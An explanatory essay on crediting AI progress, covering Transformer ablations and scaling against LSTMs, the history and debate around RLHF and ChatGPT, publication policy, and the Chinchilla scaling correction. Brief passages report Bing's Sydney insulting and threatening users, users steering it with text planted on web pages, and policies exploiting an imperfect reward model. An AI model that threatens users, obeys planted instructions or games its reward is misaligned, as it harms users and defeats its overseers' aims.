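- Position encodings add a pattern of sine waves to each token, because attention alone cannot detect word order.

A note on contributions in the Transformer paper credits Noam Shazeer with proposing scaled dot-product attention, multi-head attention and the parameter-free position representation. It also credits Niki Parmar with testing "countless model variants", and Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez with writing new software that greatly improved the results. Some of the paper's success therefore came from know-how in testing and engineering.

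On English-to-German translation, Vaswani and colleagues reported these scores and estimates of training compute:

| System | BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GNMT, Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Several ConvS2S models combined | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

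The base model beat GNMT with a seventh of the compute, which suggests a compute-equivalent gain of at least 7x. But Vaswani and colleagues estimated compute by multiplying training time by an assumed speed for each type of GPU. This method overestimates the arithmetic done by a network that leaves the GPU partly idle, so the 7x includes some of the benefit of parallel training.

The paper's own ablations changed one thing at a time in the base model, which scored 25.8 on a separate set of sentences used for development:

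| Change | BLEU | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers instead of six | 23.7 | −2.1 |
| No dropout | 24.6 | −1.2 |
| One attention head instead of eight | 24.9 | −0.9 |
| Keys of 16 numbers instead of 64 | 25.1 | −0.7 |
| No label smoothing | 25.3 | −0.5 |
| 32 attention heads | 25.4 | −0.4 |
| Learned position encodings instead of sine waves | 25.7 | −0.1 |

Dropout, then five years old, mattered more than having several attention heads. Label smoothing, which trains a model to be slightly less certain of the right answer, improved BLEU by half a point but worsened perplexity from 4.67 to 4.92, so whether it helped depends on the measure.

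The biggest omission from the ablations in "Attention Is All You Need" is a recurrent network trained with the same recipe. Without this test of the main claim, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from replacing recurrence. Vaswani and colleagues also didn't report results without residual connections, layer normalisation or Adam.

### The same techniques in a recurrent network

A year later, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018), a Google group that included two of the Transformer's inventors, ran the missing comparison in *The Best of Both Worlds*. They argued that new designs come with a "bag of tricks" that their papers often under-document, and that many of these tricks would also help older designs. Starting from GNMT, they built an improved recurrent network, RNMT+, with six LSTM layers that read the source sentence in both directions and eight that produced the translation.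 They added multi-head attention, layer normalisation and label smoothing. They trained it synchronously, so that all the processors pooled their corrections before each update, and used a learning rate that rose at the start.

Chen and colleagues trained every system except GNMT themselves, with the same data preparation and the same scoring:

| System | English to French | English to German |
|---|---|---|
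| GNMT (published score) | 38.95 | 24.67 |
| ConvS2S | 39.49 | 25.01 |
| Transformer, big | 40.73 | 27.94 |
| RNMT+ | 41.00 | 28.49 |

The Transformer scored 3.3 points higher than GNMT in German, but RNMT+ scored higher still. A recurrent network could therefore translate slightly better than a Transformer at this size and on this task. The borrowed techniques may not account for all of RNMT+'s improvement over GNMT, because Chen and colleagues also rearranged GNMT's layers.

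They then removed four of the techniques, one at a time, from both systems. These are the changes in the English-to-French score:

| Technique removed | RNMT+ | Transformer, big |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | −0.67 | −0.24 |
| Multi-head attention | −0.56 | −0.90 |
| Synchronous training | −1.32 | training failed |
| Layer normalisation | training failed | training failed |

The cumulative view predicts interactions like these. Label smoothing helped the recurrent network almost three times as much as it helped the Transformer, and the experiment gives no separate value for layer normalisation because neither system could train without it. Chen and colleagues also got good results from mixing the designs. A Transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder scored 41.12, while the reverse pairing scored only 39.92. Their best hybrids reached 41.67 in French and 28.84 in German, higher than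 either original design.

The experiment weakens the case for crediting the architecture more than the case for crediting the paper, because multi-head attention, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced, also helped the recurrent network. Someone who credits the paper with better translation can therefore count part of RNMT+'s score as further evidence.

The Transformer also kept its speed advantage. Both systems took about 120 hours to train on the French data, but RNMT+ used 32 GPUs and the Transformer used 16. RNMT+ therefore used twice the GPU time, even though it did slightly less arithmetic per sentence. A compute-equivalent gain counts only arithmetic, so it would exclude this advantage, and faster training was one of the main benefits Vaswani and colleagues claimed.

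### A gain that grows with compute

Chen's comparison used one model size on one task, so it could not show what happens as training budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues tested this for language models. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million, using the same web text and 40 tokens per parameter. They tuned the learning rate (the size of each correction) separately for each design. They used a one-layer LSTM because a two-layer version did worse at every size, and left out dropout because it also made the LSTM worse.

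They then fitted a scaling law to the best results at each level of compute C:

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093

Ten times more compute reduces the loss above the irreducible 1.9 by about 14% for an LSTM and 19% for a Transformer. That difference looks small, but it compounds. Setting the two losses equal shows that the compute-equivalent gain f(C), where C is the LSTM's compute, rises in proportion to

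C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C^0.28

Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 and 29x at a loss of 4.4, which takes an LSTM about a hundred times more compute to reach. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore multiplies the gain by about 1.9. At 2017 compute levels, they estimated the gain at about 77x, slightly above the 60x that Ho and colleagues had attributed to the same change.

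Those figures compare LSTMs with a modern Transformer, but modifications made after 2017 explain little of the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four of them, the exponent fell only slightly, from 0.093 to 0.089, and the modern version was just 1.33x more efficient than the reverted one. The steeper slope therefore seems to come from the original 2017 design.

Because the Transformer's slope is steeper than the LSTM's, the measured effect credited to the 2017 paper increases whenever somebody trains a larger model. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, as developers' budgets grow along the historical trend, Transformers appear to gain about 63% a year in efficiency over LSTMs, even without new ideas. After five years the apparent gain would be 11.5 times larger, though the same models show no progress when measured against other Transformers.

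*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) suggests a reason for the widening gap. In that study, LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a text as well as Transformers did but fell behind on later ones, as one would expect if an LSTM's fixed-size memory limits its performance. Gundlach and colleagues used texts of only 128 tokens, so longer texts might have widened the gap further.

### Limits of the scaling experiment

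The most important weakness is that Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with a plain LSTM without attention, whereas the recurrent networks in Chen's study had it. The 77x they attribute to the Transformer therefore includes all the gains from attention, even those Bahdanau and Cheng had already shown in 2014 and 2016. A deep LSTM with attention and layer normalisation would be a fairer baseline for measuring what the 2017 paper added, and its slope could well be steeper than 0.067.

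The LSTMs also had few parameters outside the vocabulary table, which both designs need and which has one row for each of the 50,257 tokens. In the largest LSTM, this table takes up about 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters, leaving little more than 1 million for the recurrent part. The largest Transformer has about 16 million parameters outside its table. The LSTM's training corrections also reached back only 32 tokens, a common way to save computation with such networks, while the Transformer could learn from all 128.

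Better tuning might also improve the LSTM's slope. Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) gives some support to this possibility, reporting that a redesigned LSTM, the xLSTM, reaches a lower loss than a Transformer for the same training compute. The xLSTM is a much later design, so this result is little evidence of what researchers could have built in 2017, but it suggests that recurrence itself need not cause a shallow slope.

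Finally, the larger gains depend on extrapolation. The largest LSTM used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, estimated as 6 × N × D. The fitted curve implies that an LSTM would need several times that much compute to reach the loss where the gain is 29x, so even the 29x is probably somewhat beyond the data. Reaching the loss where the gain is 77x would take about 30 times more compute again. If the 7.9x is right but the difference between the exponents is 25% smaller or larger, the 77x becomes roughly 44x or 136x. The gain is large in either case, but its size is uncertain by a factor of about three.

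### One large invention, or a step made valuable by scaling

On the first reading, the Transformer is the kind of invention that supports paper-level attribution. It changed the slope of the scaling law, which later modifications hardly did, and by Gundlach's extrapolation it was the largest single source of efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023. Developers who had spent the same money on LSTMs would have got much weaker models.

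The case for cumulative attribution starts with the Transformer's gain on a small budget, which was only 7.9x. A recurrent network with the right techniques could also match the Transformer at translation. Most of the larger gain appeared because other people paid for bigger computers and learned how to use them.

A Shapley division shows how much this choice affects the Transformer's share of the credit. The baseline is an LSTM on a small compute budget, and each improvement is measured by how much more compute the LSTM would need to match it. Switching to a Transformer is worth 7.9x. Keeping the LSTM and using 27 times more compute, which is enough to take the Transformer from a loss of 5.3 to 4.4, is worth 27x. Doing both is worth about 780x, because switching to a Transformer is worth 29x at the larger budget. The separate gains multiply to only 213x, and the remaining factor of 3.7 comes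 from combining the new design with the larger budget. Splitting that factor equally gives the Transformer about 15x and the extra compute about 52x. A supporter of paper-level attribution would credit the Transformer with the full 29x, and a supporter of the cumulative view could credit it with only 7.9x.

Both figures are correct answers to different questions, but neither can be credited to the 2017 paper alone. The LSTM in this calculation has no attention, so both figures include gains from attention, which predates the paper. The paper's own share is smaller, but none of these studies measured by how much.

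The effect on timing is easier to bound. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 77x gain at the scale of 2017 saves at most 1.9 years. The limit rises at larger scales, since a field that stayed with LSTMs would fall further behind as it scaled up. But the delay could also have been shorter, because another group might have found the design soon. All the main parts were public by July 2016, and the ConvS2S group published a translation system without recurrence in May 2017, a month before the Transformer appeared. A delay of many years therefore seems unlikely, though there is no sign that the ConvS2S group was about to try attention alone.

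## Learning from human feedback, from a 2017 paper to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Researchers who worried about the safety of future AI did much of the early work on RLHF. OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT, the chatbot whose success in late 2022 set off a rush of investment in AI. Attributing this progress therefore means assigning blame as well as credit. Critics accuse those researchers of speeding up a technology they considered dangerous, and the defence depends partly on how much difference their work made.

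### How the method works

Training on web text teaches a language model to continue text, which is not the same as answering a question well. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better. RLHF uses those choices in three steps:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict people's choices.
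3. The first model, which researchers call the policy, writes new answers. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

In the second step, researchers assume that a person's choice between answers A and B depends only on the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

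If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the model until it gives high probabilities to the choices people made.

The reward model only approximates what people like. A policy that trains against it for too long finds answers that score well but read badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty in the third step, and the policy maximises

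score − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities of the answer before and after the change, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer becomes four times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty is 1.39β.

Developers of language systems usually add a step before the other three, called supervised fine-tuning, a form of imitation learning in which people write good answers and the model learns to copy them. Much of the later dispute is about how well imitation would have worked on its own.

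### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano and five colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* in 2017. The formula it used for paired comparisons dates from 1952, and several groups had already trained simpler programs on human preferences. The 2017 paper showed that the approach worked with deep networks and a practical amount of feedback. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons of short video clips, which took a person less than an hour to judge.

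Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, recalls that most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human evaluations. He wanted to show that it was practical because he had in mind harder safety methods that also learn from human evaluations, such as debate, in which AI systems argue and a person decides which is right.

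In mid-2017 Alec Radford helped Christiano build a language prototype with an LSTM, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, which had to build a lot of new software and finished its first language project in 2019. The cumulative view predicts this sort of delay, since the idea existed but the models and tools it needed did not. However, the evidence is only one prototype, recalled more than five years later without any figures.

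The 2019 project trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 60,000 human comparisons of summaries. The resulting model mostly copied sentences from the source text. A 2020 follow-up, *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, got much better results. People preferred summaries from its 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation.

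InstructGPT, in early 2022, extended the method from summaries to instructions of all kinds. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers. On prompts like those from OpenAI's customers, raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters chose InstructGPT about 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of good answers, so some of the gain was available without further training.

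*InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short note from the time, describes the result as equal performance with about 100 times fewer parameters. This overstates the result, because raters can prefer a small model's style of answering even when the large model knows more. The note also calls InstructGPT the culmination of a series of papers that began in 2017, and raises the question of how much of the result came from the algorithm and how much from the human preference data. A reader of the paper could copy the algorithm but would have to pay for new data. The paper has twenty authors, according to the episode notes of TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning. They include Christiano, Jan Leike, who also worked on the 2017 paper, and John Schulman, whose team had designed the reinforcement-learning algorithm that InstructGPT used.

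OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The company had trained it with nearly the same method as InstructGPT, but on conversations and starting from a stronger model, GPT-3.5. The survey *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* soon described RLHF as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models. Reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check became prominent later.

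### The argument over ChatGPT

Christiano published his defence on the forum LessWrong in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared. He argued that RLHF did not yet matter much to AI companies' revenue, that imitation learning worked nearly as well, and that cruder fixes could deal with the obvious problems. He also argued that as the method became more valuable, somebody else became more certain to develop it. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that all his work at OpenAI on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

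One critic commented on the post that this was baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. The critic thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic also said that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft, put ChatGPT's effect at something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF.

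Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a good deal between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but he thought the product mattered more. ChatGPT was an easy-to-try conversational assistant for ordinary users, while OpenAI had offered the earlier models mainly to software developers. The public also hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought a chatbot that only imitated good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

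They also disagreed about whether others would have developed the method. The critic pointed out that Anthropic was the only other lab focused on capabilities that had set up its own RLHF system, and discounted it because many of its staff came from OpenAI. The critic put the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was almost two and a half years, which makes the absence of competitors more striking.

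Christiano's best example of someone who would have done the work anyway was Schulman, who he thought had led the team that built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3's success. The critic was not convinced, because Schulman cared about safety too and might have stayed away if someone had persuaded him that RLHF would speed up commercialisation.

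*Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023) names two other chatbots that used the method, DeepMind's Sparrow and Anthropic's Claude. They are weak evidence of multiple discovery, because DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. They show that the method spread quickly among people who already knew it, but give little indication of when a group with no connection to the 2017 paper would have found it.

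*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply from the AI safety company Conjecture, disputes the assumption that useful ideas get found quickly. Few researchers worked at the cutting edge, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure. An idea that seems obvious to one researcher may not occur to others for years.

### Would imitation have been enough?

The dispute is mainly about how RLHF compares with imitation, and the evidence is mixed. Christiano cited two models that OpenAI had tuned differently, text-davinci-002 with supervised training and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. The comparisons he had seen suggested that RLHF had a real but modest advantage.

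Other commenters explained that this test is weaker than it seems because both models used human feedback. The supervised model had learned to imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, a procedure that one commenter counted as reinforcement learning. The newer model may also have had other improvements. At best, the comparison isolates the effect of the reinforcement-learning algorithm, and it doesn't show what a chatbot would have been like without any human ratings.

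The 2020 summarization results are clearer evidence for RLHF, because a model trained with human feedback beat one ten times its size that was trained only to imitate human-written summaries. But summarization is a single task, and ChatGPT's appeal also depended on many other things.

More evidence came in February 2023, when Microsoft released a chatbot, also known as Sydney, in its Bing search engine. Sydney insulted and threatened some users. The critic relied on a guess by the writer Gwern that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and concluded that imitation did not produce a viable product. Another commenter blamed careless training instead. Sydney often repeated itself, which text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, although neither used RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, so users could steer it by planting text on web pages.

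Both sides could be partly right. One commenter guessed that RLHF improves good answers only a little but does more to prevent bad ones. If so, RLHF could be technically modest but commercially important, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a great deal about its worst answers, which barely affect average scores on ordinary tests.

### When the credits exceed the total

Christiano's broadest objection was to the critic's arithmetic. People could make claims like the $10 billion one for the existence of OpenAI, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the Transformer and good GPUs. He thought that credits of this size would add up to far more than all the variation in AI investment that needed explaining.

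Another commenter replied that this need not be a mistake. Suppose two people found a company and neither would have done it without the other. Removing either founder removes the whole company, so each gets credit for all of it, and the credits add up to twice the company's value. Similarly, if ChatGPT needed GPT-3.5, human feedback and a free website, and losing any one of them would have meant losing the $10 billion, then each of the three gets credit for the full $10 billion.

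Each figure is a correct estimate of what would have happened without that part, but it is a mistake to add the figures up or treat them as shares of blame. A regulator who fined the makers of all three parts for their removal effects would collect $30 billion for a $10 billion effect. A Shapley division would charge each maker a third of the $10 billion. Neither calculation shows whether human feedback was indispensable.

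Christiano later conceded a related point to the critic. Suppose 100 independent influences each push annual investment up or down by $10 billion. Some pushes cancel others, so the typical swing in the total is only √100 × $10 billion, or $100 billion, even though the sizes of the pushes add up to $1,000 billion. An influence can therefore be worth $10 billion even if many others are worth as much.

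The two then found that they disagreed much less than they had thought. The critic assumed total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while the critic favoured 8 to 16 weeks. A third commenter thought the investment total was far too high and guessed that the major companies would spend about $50 billion in 2023, which would make $10 billion a 20% increase.

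### How much time RLHF could have saved

The table shows the counterfactual timing formula applied to RLHF, using the same illustrative growth rate of 10x a year as before. The calculation doesn't account for the chance that another group would have found the method sooner.

| What the gain measures | Gain | Time for growth to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' preference, small InstructGPT against large GPT-3 | 135x | 2.1 years |
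| RLHF against good imitation learning | 2x (assumed) | 3.6 months |
| Prediction error on ordinary text | about 1x | about zero |

The 135x is the ratio of the two models' parameters. It is also roughly the ratio of their original training compute, because OpenAI trained both sizes of GPT-3 on the same amount of text. If we also assume that another group would have developed RLHF after a year, the first limit falls to one year and the others stay the same.

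Without the 2017 paper, developers could still have used imitation and better prompts, so the first row does not describe that scenario. The second row fits it better, but nobody has measured its gain. Even if chatbots had been less pleasant to use for a full year, the underlying models would not have been delayed by a year, because their abilities come mostly from the initial training.

The investment that followed ChatGPT needs a separate calculation. If 2% to 5% more money buys 2% to 5% more effective compute, and the increase lasts, progress moves forward by ln(1.02)/ln(10) to ln(1.05)/ln(10) years, or about three to eight days. The critic thought that money drawn in by ChatGPT would speed up advanced AI three to five times as much as other AI spending. Multiplying the increase by three to five gives 6% to 25%, or about 9 to 35 days. The critic's own estimate of 8 to 16 weeks also allowed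 for further investment and a small chance that the race between companies had become much more intense. All these figures are for ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF's share is smaller.

Conjecture argues that even a small step can matter greatly if it comes early, because progress grows exponentially. This is only partly right, because raising an exponential curve by 5% widens the gap in capability over time but makes each level arrive earlier by the same number of days. An early step saves more time than a late one only if it also changes the growth rate, for instance by drawing new companies into the field. The critic feared this effect from Google and Microsoft.

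### Does a small share excuse anyone?

If thousands of people contribute to progress, each can argue that their own part was too small to matter. Conjecture answers that if every safety researcher reasoned this way, their small accelerations would quickly add up. A hundred projects that each brought AI forward by three days would together bring it forward by ten months, provided their effects were independent.

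The philosopher Derek Parfit examined such pleas in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his examples, a thousand torturers each press a button that imperceptibly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims, and together they cause agony. Parfit concludes that each torturer acts wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together harm people. So under the cumulative view, nobody is excused merely because their share is small.

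However, Parfit also rejects crediting each person with an equal share of what a group does. Suppose four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform. A fifth person is available, and one of the original four could instead save ten other people alone. Under equal shares, that rescuer gets credit for 25 lives by staying and only ten by leaving. But the fifth person would take the empty place, so leaving saves ten more lives in total. The choice should depend on the difference it makes. Shapley values have the same weakness as a guide to action.

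The example of the miners supports Christiano's point about replacement only if the replacement arrives in time. If others would have developed RLHF two years later, the early researchers are responsible for the effects of having it two years sooner. Christiano can't fully avoid this conclusion, because he also says that doing the work early was valuable and let researchers start sooner on the next problem. The critic noticed the same tension in earlier conversations, in which people defended RLHF research by saying both that it was unlikely to happen otherwise and that it was commercially unimportant.

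Christiano accepts that he sped up AI slightly but argues that the benefits to safety research were larger. He also thinks that most useful safety work will happen once AI systems are close to being dangerous, so extra time before then is worth less. Someone who rejects those judgements can blame him for a small acceleration, but blaming him for everything that followed ChatGPT would repeat the founders' double counting.

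The general charge has continued since the argument about RLHF. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that much well-intentioned work on AI alignment (trying to make AI systems do what people want) speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities.

### Induction heads and the choice to publish

Interpretability research, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, offers a smaller example. In 2022 a group at Anthropic described induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely to follow. The designers of H3, a proposed alternative to the Transformer, made a small test of this ability. Earlier alternatives did badly on it, so they built a layer that could pass. The designers of Hyena, a 2023 successor to H3, also drew on such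 tests, and their model matched a Transformer's quality with 20% less training compute on texts of about 2,000 tokens.

A 20% saving is a 1.25x gain, worth at most 35 days of progress at 10x a year. Only part of that gain can be credited to the interpretability work, because H3 and Hyena also drew on years of work on other kinds of network, and similar memory tests already existed. Still, research meant only to understand models helped other people design them.

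Researchers deciding whether to publish should therefore estimate the difference that publication would make, even if they would deserve little of the credit. That difference depends mostly on how soon others would otherwise find the result and what they could do with it before then. The timing is easy to misjudge. Conjecture gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to write out its reasoning. A small circle around the game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it became widely known. AI labs then began training models to use it, which improved them significantly.

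Some researchers justify publishing their work by saying that it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. *A note about differential technological development* rejects this defence because safety work may need serial time, meaning years in which each step has to wait for the one before. Adding researchers can't make up for losing those years. Christiano counters that withholding advances lets unused capabilities build up, making progress slower now but more abrupt later. Conjecture replies that drawing out those capabilities early itself speeds up AI.

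Small effects are easier to judge across a laboratory's whole publication policy than one paper at a time. A single paper that saves the field a week may be well worth publishing for its safety benefits. A laboratory that publishes fifty such papers could bring AI forward by almost a year, and it should weigh that total against the benefits of all fifty. It can also publish a safety finding while withholding the engineering details that would make a model cheaper to train.

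## The Chinchilla correction to model scaling, 2022

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute must choose between a large model trained on less text and a smaller one trained on more. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so doubling the parameters N means halving the tokens D. OpenAI researchers published a rule for this choice in 2020, but it favoured models that were much too large. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues corrected the rule in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and trained a model called Chinchilla to test the correction. They needed no new network design, so their paper's contribution is easier to identify than that of human feedback in ChatGPT, which combined many changes at once.

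### The two rules

The older rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, in which Jared Kaplan and nine colleagues trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that as training compute C increases, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27. Hoffmann's group at DeepMind found that both grow roughly as C^0.5, with about 20 tokens per parameter.

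| Growth in compute | Kaplan: model size | Kaplan: text | Chinchilla: model size and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 5.4x | 1.9x | 3.2x each |
| 1,000x | 155x | 6.5x | 32x each |

Both groups agreed that it wastes compute to train a large model until its loss stops falling. They disagreed about how early to stop.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and estimated the best split in three ways:

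1. They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and found the size with the lowest loss.
3. They fitted the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to the final losses and calculated the best split from it.

The exponents for model size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, well below Kaplan's 0.73. The group also tested the two rules directly at 10²¹ FLOP, where Kaplan's rule gives an optimal size of about 4.7 billion parameters and theirs gives about 2.8 billion. They trained both models with the same batch size and learning rate, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

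### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind had already trained a very large model, Gopher. The new estimates put the best model size for Gopher's compute budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the top of that range for Chinchilla and trained it with about the same compute as Gopher.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
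| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.2% | 80.8% |

In March 2022, Chinchilla scored higher on MMLU than the 63.4% that professional-level forecasters had expected as the best score in June 2023. Because it was smaller, it also needed less compute to run.

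However, the two models differed in other ways. Chinchilla used AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer, and kept a more precise copy of its parameters during training. In a test with a 680-million-parameter model, these two changes alone gave a clear improvement. The mix of training text and the tokenization also changed slightly. So the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla overstates the effect of the new split by an unknown amount. The comparison at 10²¹ FLOP is cleaner, but it used several hundred times less compute.

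### Why the groups disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference from Kaplan's results to the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, and Kaplan's group used one schedule length for every run. Partway through a long schedule, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is higher than it would be in a run planned to stop at that point. Hoffmann's group thought this had distorted Kaplan's exponents, and also pointed out that many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters.

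The explanation about the schedule did not hold up well. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result on two datasets and found three causes:

- Kaplan's group left out the computation in the last layer, which produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In a small model this is a large part of the work.
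- They used the same warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, for short and long runs.
- They did not tune the optimizer separately for each scale.

After correcting these, Porian and colleagues got excellent agreement with Chinchilla's rule and found that carefully lowering the learning rate was not essential.

In the same month, Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached an overlapping answer by simulation. Kaplan's group had counted parameters without the vocabulary table. Suppose a small model has 9 million parameters in its table and 1 million elsewhere, while a larger one has 50 million and 100 million. The larger model is 15 times the size of the smaller one, but 100 times the size if the tables are not counted. Pearce and Song used Chinchilla's loss formula to simulate results for 20 models in Kaplan's size range, left the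 tables out of the parameter counts, and got an exponent close to 0.73.

Kaplan's measurements were therefore reasonable for small models whose size was counted that way, and the error came from extrapolating them to large models. Hoffmann's paper deserves credit for the better rule, but other researchers explained why the two results differed two years later.

### An error in the correction

Hoffmann's third method had a fault of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 245 results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. They set aside five outliers and fitted the formula again:

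| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while the new ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann's group had used. Hoffmann's group confirmed that the original fit was off because they had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made the fitting program stop too early. Rounding β to 0.28 in the published text further worsened the fit. Besiroglu and colleagues also estimated that margins of error as narrow as those reported would have required about 600,000 training runs.

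This had little effect on the practical advice, because the other two methods didn't depend on the faulty fit. Other groups have since confirmed that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate, though one found that the best ratio of text to model size is lower for higher-quality text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the ratio of 20 as an empirical calibration, and notes that developers now train small models on far more text than that because small models are cheap to run.

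Part of Kaplan's work has also remained useful after Chinchilla corrected its exponents. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with the way Kaplan's loss formula links model size and data. On a collection of runs called Farseer, the combined formula had lower prediction errors than Chinchilla's in all eight comparisons, by 6% to 84%.

### A gain that depends on the budget

Gundlach and colleagues calculated what the correction was worth. They assumed that Chinchilla's loss formula is true and that a developer splits compute C by Kaplan's rule:

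N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73

D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27

The compute-equivalent gain from switching to the best split is then

M(C) = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ × C × (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512

The two terms in the brackets are the loss from the model's limited size and the loss from its limited text. At 10²³ FLOP they are 0.056 and 0.371, so most of the avoidable loss comes from a shortage of text. Their sum, 0.427, raised to the power 6.512 is 0.00394. Multiplying by 1,850 gives a gain of 7.3x.

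The formula relies on the rounded constants from Hoffmann's faulty fit, so the last column repeats the calculation with Besiroglu's.

| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters under Kaplan's rule | Tokens under Kaplan's rule | Gain, Gundlach's formula | Gain, Besiroglu's constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.27 billion | 6.2 billion | 1.0x | 1.0x |
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion | 12 billion | 1.2x | 1.1x |
| 10²¹ | 7.7 billion | 22 billion | 1.8x | 1.5x |
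| 1.3 × 10²² | 50 billion | 43 billion | 3.7x | 2.4x |
| 10²³ | 222 billion | 75 billion | 7.3x | 3.9x |

The Chinchilla correction was very valuable to a company with 10²³ FLOP but made almost no difference to a university group with 10²⁰. The gain is small at low budgets because the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules for model size nearly agree around 10¹⁹ FLOP, and because a moderate error in model size wastes little compute. By Kaplan's estimate, a model 2.2 times the ideal size needs only 20% more compute.

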